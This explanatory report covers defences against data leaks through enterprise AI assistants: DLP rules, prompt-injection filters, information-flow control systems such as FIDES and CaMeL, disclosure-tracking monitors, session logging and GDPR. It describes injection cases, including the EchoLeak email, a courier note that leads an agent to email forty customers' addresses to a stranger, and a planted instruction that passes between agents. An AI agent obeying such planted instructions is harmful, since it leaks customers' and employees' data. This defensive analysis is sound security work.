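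Microsoft Defender similarly has detections for attempted injections against Copilot from a user, internet address or session already considered risky. An application can also act on the first signal immediately. If the attack detector flags a courier's reply, the retailer's assistant could finish answering the customer but hold any outgoing email containing personal data, even if DLP would normally only record it.

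### Keeping outside email from Copilot

Some controls reduce both risks without anyone having to compare alerts. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes one that Microsoft had put into public preview by July 2026, with general release planned for late January 2027. An administrator adds a DLP rule that stops Copilot from using email sent from outside the organisation. The service identifies these emails by comparing the sender's domain with the domains the organisation has registered as its own. Employees can still receive and read them, but Copilot can't find, quote or summarise them.

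Although this is a DLP rule, it doesn't look for sensitive data. It doesn't look for instructions either, so attackers can't get past it by rewording them. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. This rule should stop attacks that arrive that way. It also keeps clients' confidential emails out of Copilot's answers.

The rule deprives Copilot of a lot of useful information. If the retailer's buyer asked for a summary of suppliers' offers, Copilot couldn't use the suppliers' own emails. The rule also applies to old messages, so the same question can get a different answer the day after an administrator turns the rule on. If a company runs several linked Microsoft 365 environments, the rule treats its sister companies as outsiders. Office 365 IT Pros suggest limiting the rule to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives.

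The rule also has gaps. If an employee forwards an outside email to a colleague, the new message has an internal sender, so Copilot can presumably read it. The rule doesn't cover instructions in shared documents, because they aren't email.

Microsoft also filters email for prompt injections before delivery. According to Microsoft's *Prompt injection protection for email* (2026), Defender for Office 365 treats a detected injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines the message. The filter is on by default for customers with the Plan 2 or E5 licence. It entered preview in July 2026, and Microsoft postponed its general release from early September to early October.

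The filter lets suppliers' ordinary emails reach Copilot, but it can only stop attacks it recognises. Its mistakes are also more disruptive, because when it wrongly blocks a supplier's email, the buyer doesn't receive it until someone releases it. The DLP rule would only have kept the email from Copilot.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) recommends both controls and points out that the DLP rule also covers messages that arrived before the filter existed. It also warns about shared mailboxes, because Copilot can read any that the employee can open. A customer-service mailbox receives a lot of outside email and needs the right licence for the filter. The retailer could reasonably use the filter for everyone and apply the stricter rule only to its directors and finance staff.

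### Tracking data from source to destination

The outside-email rule is based on a message's source, regardless of its wording. Data-flow tracking applies the same approach to every piece of data an agent handles, and also checks where each piece may go.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, FIDES. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether outsiders could have written it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against rules, such as one that blocks important actions that untrusted text could have influenced and another that blocks sending data to anyone who may not read it.

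This is enough to catch the reply to Marco. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply without approval. The code doesn't need to detect sales figures in the reply, so it works however the agent words them.

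FIDES stores untrusted text under a variable name and gives the main model only the name, because reading even one outside email would make the whole conversation untrusted. If the main model needs information from the text, it queries a second model that has no tools. It can restrict the answer to yes or no, for example when checking whether an email contains a meeting request.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

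1. The main model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A separate program runs it and records where each value came from.
3. A second model, without tools, reads any untrusted text and returns what the program needs.
4. Before each tool call, code checks the values against the security rules.

For the coffee machine, the program would look up the order, get the delivery date from the courier and email the date to the address on the customer's account. An instruction in the delivery notes couldn't add another email, because the main model would have finished writing the program before the notes were retrieved.

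Neither system solves all four cases. Both can stop an agent from copying credentials to an outsider, and rules about who may read data can stop the reply to Marco. But a planted instruction can still cause the second model to return a false summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. FIDES also might not stop a pasted customer list, because by default it labels whatever the user types as trusted and public.

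### Task success and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o. With the checks on, none succeeded, not counting a few results that the researchers excluded after manual review because the benchmark had counted them wrongly or the researchers' rules allowed them. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

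| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent in that comparison was running the same checks. Average task success falls from about 84% to 50% when FIDES replaces an unprotected agent. The rules are meant to stop some of the lost tasks. In many banking tasks, for instance, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an injection works.

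FIDES loses fewer tasks with stronger models. It completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with the weaker model. Both models are now old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that these losses tend to shrink as models improve.

Small models complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a company's own machines. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. They also processed 93,700 tokens per task, over three times as many as without a defence. Many of the failures came from models that couldn't write a working program, which happened 68% of the time with one model, so these results are weak evidence of how CaMeL performs with a leading model.

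Xu and colleagues propose a simpler design in which the agent commits to its actions before it reads any outside data. Code then blocks any recipient or amount the user didn't state. None of the same attacks succeeded, and the design used 17,100 tokens per task, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, which is hardly better than CaMeL.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 tasks on a simulated desktop cost $5.40 in model fees with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Costa and colleagues say they hadn't tried to make FIDES efficient. Even so, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 33 of 41 injection defences require extra computing, and that most can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what a tool returns. The retailer's support work includes many such tasks, since the right reply to a customer about a late parcel depends on what the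 courier reports.

### Where the guarantee breaks

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass text to one another. Peters-Gill et al. built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent had the results summarised and pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction.

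The researchers had deliberately set no rules on where data could go, and a simple ban on outside recipients would have stopped this email. In their larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. The rate fell to zero when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data to one another through separate channels. Protecting each agent separately therefore removes most of the risk, but a company can't use it to guarantee the security of the whole system.

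### Adoption so far

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. It has also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for GitHub's command-line coding agent, though that version covers only some tools so far. GitHub's MCP server can now label what it returns, marking content from public projects as untrusted and content from private ones as private.

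By default, the Agent Framework version treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a courier API that a developer forgot to label would bypass both rules without raising an alert. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. It advises against using FIDES for agents whose worst mistake would be a wrong answer, or whose data all comes from one trusted source and goes to one trusted destination. The retailer's refund assistant fits neither description, so it would be a better candidate than a chatbot that only answers questions from the help pages.

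### Whether to extend DLP or replace it

Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told IT Brew that traditional DLP is outmatched by AI-driven work. He described DLP as suited to cases where a person downloads a file and sends it to someone outside. An agent can connect directly to the source through MCP, so there may be no download for DLP to catch. Bales would add controls closer to the data, such as restricting which parts of SharePoint people and AI tools can reach.

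He still doesn't want companies to abandon DLP, because employees will go on sharing things they shouldn't. Hillary Baron of the Cloud Security Alliance, which ran the survey on blocked leaks, considers DLP "more relevant than ever" because data now has more ways to leave. Gartner expects the DLP market to grow by 20% a year, which suggests companies will keep buying these products, but it isn't evidence that the products can control agents.

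Some vendors are extending DLP to cover an agent's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* reports on a product that infers what the user wants and compares the agent's actions with it. The product also looks for data that becomes sensitive in combination. A name, a date of birth and a diagnosis might each pass alone, but the product can mask one of them before all three appear together. It applies the same classifications to stored data and to data an agent is using, so a company doesn't have to define "confidential" twice.

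This approach could help with the reply to Marco if the product also knew who may see the sales figures. But a planted instruction or an ambiguous request could lead the product to infer the wrong purpose for the user's request. The announcement includes the vendor's claims but no test results. A buyer could ask for detection and false-positive rates measured on its own agents' traffic, including harmless tasks that take an unusual route.

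Data-flow tracking is more predictable, but it can't replace DLP because it can enforce limits only on data already identified as sensitive. Costa and colleagues determined an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. A file's access permissions are less reliable because they are often too broad. A sensitivity label or a DLP classifier can supply a stricter limit, which the tracking system can enforce even after the agent rewords the text. For the retailer, that would mean keeping DLP on employees' chatbots and feeding its classifications to the agents that can send email or issue refunds.

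## Session records and patterns across many messages

A manager at the retailer wants to know which of his staff made an anonymous complaint about him. The company's HR assistant won't give names, but it will describe a complaint in general terms if each answer fits at least ten of the company's 400 employees. On three different days, he asks about the complainant's department, start year and pay band.

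| Answer | Employees who fit this answer | Employees who fit all the answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Works in purchasing | 12 | 12 |
| Started in 2021 | 31 | 3 |
| Is in pay band E | 45 | 1 |

Each answer passes the ten-person rule, and none matches a DLP pattern. But the manager knows his own team's start years and pay bands, so he can combine the three answers to identify one person. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this compositional leakage. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes harmless-looking questions that together extract a confidential document.

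### Adding up what the answers reveal

A monitor can keep a running total of what it has let through. *PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that use a planning model in an outside cloud, weights each field by how much it helps to identify something. For each object, it adds up the weights of the fields already disclosed and blocks any disclosure that would take the total over a limit.

Suppose the HR assistant gave department a weight of 4 and the other two fields 3 each, with a limit of 8. It would answer the first two questions, for a total of 7, and refuse the third. By then the manager would have only three suspects, which the assistant would miss because fixed weights don't reflect how the answers combine. If it had instead counted the employees who fit all the answers so far, it would have refused the second question. *PlanTwin* mentions this stronger check, called k-anonymity monitoring,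 where *k* is the smallest group the system may reveal.

A password has no fields to count, so *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) estimates how much each answer reveals about a secret. A trained scorer compares the answer with the real secret and with 16 decoys. The score is about zero if the answer fits the real secret no better than the decoys, and close to the maximum of log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, if it fits only the real secret. The system adds up the scores, masks parts of the answer when the total reaches 90% of a budget, and blocks the answer at 100%.

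With a budget of 12 bits, the system can't block a conversation before the third answer, however revealing the answers are, so a password leaked in a single answer needs a different check. The scoring method also tends to underestimate leaks, so a conversation within budget may still have leaked a lot. Chauhan and Revankar tested the method on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with about six small leaks. They found that the running total caught attacks that checks on single messages missed, but they call the result preliminary.

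Slow leaks may also be less common than these designs assume. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured disclosures between agents over progressively longer conversations. Of the first-time disclosures, 62.2% came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. Requests for confirmation led to a disclosure about 26% of the time, compared with less than 3% for other kinds of message. If people behave similarly, careful checks on the first few messages would catch most leaks, although a disgruntled manager may leak data more slowly than an agent does.

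### Leaks across several sessions

A monitor that resets its total with each new chat would miss the manager, because he asked his questions on different days. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) studies the same problem in AI tutors, which should help students without giving them the answer. A student can still get the whole answer by asking for one step per session.

Their defence keeps a ledger for each student of the steps the tutor has revealed and the methods it has demonstrated. Before the tutor sends a reply, software works out what the student could now do with it, and withholds the reply if she could reach the final answer or more than half of the steps she hasn't already worked out herself.

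For example, a student has a problem about a bus that travels at two speeds. She has to find the distance of each leg, the total distance and the fare. The tutor has told her the first distance and shown her how to add. If it now gave her the second distance, she could work out the total, which would complete three of the four steps. The software therefore sends a guiding question instead.

Muttineni and colleagues tested the ledger with two small models and 60 arithmetic problems. It worked best against students who asked for a full solution to the same problem with different numbers. Their success rate fell from 58% to 8% with one model and from 100% to 18% with the other. A check that reset with each session made no difference. Students following a script of honest requests still finished 98% of the problems.

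The manager's questions are more like requests for one step at a time, and the ledger did no better against those requests than the check that reset. With either defence, 6% of attempts caused leaks with one model and 7% with the other. In a simulation with longer problems and twelve sessions, the ledger reduced these leaks from 33.8% to 24.6%. A stricter limit reduced them to 13.6%, but it also reduced the share of problems that weaker honest students finished from 94.0% to 85.9%. These results are fairly weak support for tracking disclosures across sessions, although an HR assistant has an easier task than a tutor because its facts come from a table.

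A ledger for each user also fails if the manager gets a colleague to ask the third question. The company could instead keep one ledger per complaint, shared by everyone who asks about it. But then the manager's two questions might use up the limit, and the assistant would refuse an ordinary question from somebody else.

### What to record

A running total needs only a few facts about each answer. To work out how an incident happened, the security team needs much more.

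| Part of the record | Contents for the coffee-machine request |
|---|---|
| Identity | The customer's account, the session, the agent, and the account whose rights each tool used |
| Prompt | Her question, and the version of the developer's instructions |
| Retrieved items | The help passages, with their authors and dates of last change |
| Tool calls | Each tool's name and arguments, the time, and whether the call succeeded |
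| Tool results | The order row and the courier's reply, with a note of who could write each field |
| Response | The answer as the model wrote it and as the customer saw it |
| Verdicts | Each detector's score, its threshold and what the application did |

Zhang and colleagues recommend recording most of these, along with a hash of each retrieved passage to show whether someone has changed it since. Keeping both versions of the answer helps find faulty masking. If a DLP scan flagged the answer but the two versions are almost identical, the application probably failed to remove the sensitive part.

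Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring fourteen types of threat, but their position paper reports no tests. It therefore provides no evidence of how many incidents such a record would uncover or how many false alarms it would cause. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a company renting a closed model can't record what happens inside the provider's system.

### Reconstructing an incident

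Suppose the retailer hasn't yet restricted which orders its assistant can look up or whom it can email. An administrator notices that the company has emailed forty customers' addresses to a stranger. An analyst searches the records for the stranger's address and finds this session:

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:10 | User input | A signed-in customer asks when her coffee machine will arrive |
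| 14:06:12 | Tool result | Her order row, with nothing unusual in it |
| 14:06:14 | Tool result | The courier's reply, with an instruction in the driver's note; injection score 0.41, threshold 0.50 |
| 14:06:17 | Tool call | A search for all orders in one postcode area |
| 14:06:18 | Tool result | Forty rows of names and addresses |
| 14:06:21 | Tool call | An email containing the rows, to an address outside the company |
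| 14:06:24 | Response | "Your coffee machine should arrive on Thursday." |

A record of only identities and tool calls would have cast suspicion on the customer, because the search and the email ran in her session. The full record shows that she asked only for a date and that the instruction came from the courier, whose reply includes the account of the driver who wrote the note.

The analyst then searches for other copies of the note and finds two from that morning. In one session, the assistant ignored it. In the other, at 09:40, more than four hours before the leak, the assistant tried three order searches, which failed because the postcode was incomplete.

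The retailer can use the forty rows to identify whose data has leaked. The verdicts point to two weaknesses: the injection detector narrowly missed the note, and no DLP check covered the email tool. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of reconstruction a trace-back report and suggest using it to decide what to shut off. Here, the retailer could remove drivers' notes from the courier's replies and keep the rest of the assistant running.

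The order of events doesn't prove that the note caused the search. To test that, the analyst could run the saved prompt several times with the note and several times without it, using the same model version and settings, with the tools disconnected.

### Learning what is normal

David C advises organisations to establish what normal use looks like when they design a system. The failed tool calls at 09:40 are an example of the early warning he describes.

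Single failures are too common to investigate. If 2% of the assistant's 6,000 daily tool calls fail for ordinary reasons, that is 120 failures a day. But if failures are independent, fewer than one in a million conversations with ten calls would have five failures by chance. Failures aren't independent when the courier's service goes down, so the monitor should also check whether other customers' calls are failing at the same time.

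Normal behaviour depends on who is acting. A finance analyst might read 500 orders at the end of every month, but the support assistant should never read that many for one customer. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking how many tool calls each prompt leads to, whether a user's searches are unusually broad, and whether someone keeps resubmitting slight variations of a refused request. According to Help Net Security, models of human behaviour don't transfer well to agents, because older detection systems flag an AI coding tool that runs many processes at once even when it is working properly.

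The SANS guidance therefore recommends monitoring the riskiest agents first and collecting at least 30 days of activity before tuning the detection rules. Help Net Security notes that those agents keep running throughout the 30 days. At the volume and attack rate assumed in the earlier worked example, a company would process about 20,000 prompts in that time and receive about two attacks. The tuned rules might then treat those attacks as normal. A retailer that collects its data in October will also have no record of normal activity during the Christmas rush.

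Fixed rules, such as a limit on refunds or a ban on emailing strangers, don't need this history. They work from the first day, so the retailer should have them in place before it starts collecting records. AWS adds that the baseline for normal activity has to adapt as agents change. That reduces false alarms after an update, but it can also make a gradual increase in data access look normal.

### Grouping past conversations

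A company that already has thousands of conversations on record can sort them into groups and have someone check a few from each. Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues (2025), in *LeakSealer*, do this in five steps:

1. A small language model converts each question and answer, with any retrieved text, into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
2. Statistical methods compress the embedding to ten numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar conversations and sets aside any that fit no group.
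4. A person labels typical examples from each group, and every conversation that fits no group, as safe or unsafe. Each group's label then applies to all its members.
5. The system trains a small classifier on the labelled conversations, using a 50-number version of the embeddings, and applies it to new ones.

In one demonstration, this reduced about 5,100 conversations from a public collection called ToxicChat to 22 groups and 393 unusual cases. One group of 41 conversations had the keywords "murder, crime, logic, puzzle, riddle". The largest group had 2,048 conversations, and Panebianco and colleagues describe it as a clear attempt to get information about individuals. But only about 8% of ToxicChat is labeled unsafe, which would be roughly 400 of these conversations, so most of that group must be labeled safe. The labels cover toxic content, not privacy, but a group this large still needs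 more than a quick look at its typical conversations.

To test leak detection, they wrote and hand-labelled 1,048 conversations with an assistant that could retrieve invented emails, invoices and prescriptions. They trained the classifier on a random 80% and tested it on the rest:

| Detector | Leaks caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| LeakSealer | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59% | 87% |
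| Ministral as judge | 59% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 31% | 91% |

LeakSealer also had the highest F1 score on ToxicChat (0.72, against 0.61 for the best judges), but on OpenAI's collection of harmful content the best judge scored higher (0.79, against 0.74 for LeakSealer).

The leak results probably make it look better than it is. The invoices all followed one template and so did the prescriptions, so a random split would put very similar conversations in both the training and test sets. The other detectors were not trained on this material. Panebianco and colleagues also used the dataset's correct answers as the human labels in step 4, whereas a real reviewer would make mistakes.

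About half the test conversations contained leaks, which is far more than a company would expect. The published figures imply that LeakSealer flagged roughly 13% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 10,000 harmless conversations a day would produce about 1,300 false alarms, so the method seems better suited to periodic review than to blocking.

LeakSealer also classifies each question and answer separately. It could put the manager's three questions in one group, but it has no step that combines what their answers reveal.

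### The record as a target

A complete record stores, in one place, the data that DLP is meant to keep from spreading. Even if the application masks a card number before sending the prompt, a log of the original message contains it. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

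A log can reveal a lot about a person even if it contains no secrets such as card numbers. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studies agents that remember their users, and measures privacy loss by how many of 24 personal attributes a language model can correctly infer from everything the agent has stored. For example, an employee's questions to a chatbot about notice periods, childcare and a bad back can suggest that they are thinking of leaving, have children and have a health problem.

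The retailer should therefore mask sensitive values before writing them to the log. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the share of sensitive fields that the software masks and investigating any fall. A system that logs 20,000 sensitive fields a day and masks 98% of them would still store 400 in readable form. Masking can also make investigations harder. If the software had removed the driver's note, the analyst couldn't have found the instruction, so flagged text should go into a separate store with tighter access.

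Most analysts need only times, tool names and verdicts. The retailer could require a stated reason and a colleague's approval before anyone opens the full text, and log who reads what. Zhang and colleagues would look for staff who repeatedly inspect one user's records without good reason.

Keeping records longer helps catch slow leaks but increases what a thief could take. If the retailer deleted everything after 30 days, it would miss a leak spread across three months of questions. It could instead delete the text after 30 days and keep, for a year, a short list of the facts disclosed to each user. Muttineni and colleagues' ledger similarly stores values and hashes instead of conversations.

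### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a very similar form in the UK, covers these records whenever they concern identifiable people. Article 5 allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so the retailer has to choose one and be able to justify it.

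Recording employees' prompts is a form of workplace monitoring, and the company needs a legal basis for it under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is a poor basis, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. A company would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in security, which is valid only if employees' interests and rights don't outweigh it. The company also has to tell employees what it collects and why, and they can ask for a copy of their data.

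Article 35 requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Recording every employee's conversations with a chatbot could well meet that test, especially as some employees will mention their health, and the law protects health information more strictly. Countries can add their own employment rules, so a company with staff in several countries may need different settings in each.

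The SANS guidance recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response in immutable storage, where nobody can alter them. This stops an attacker or a dishonest administrator from destroying evidence, but it also preserves card numbers that should never have been logged. Immutable storage can also conflict with the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The retailer could set the storage lock to expire at the end of the retention period. It could also encrypt each person's text with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes the text unreadable.

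Article 5 also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If the retailer collects prompts to trace attacks, the manager can't search them to find out who asked the HR assistant how to make a complaint.
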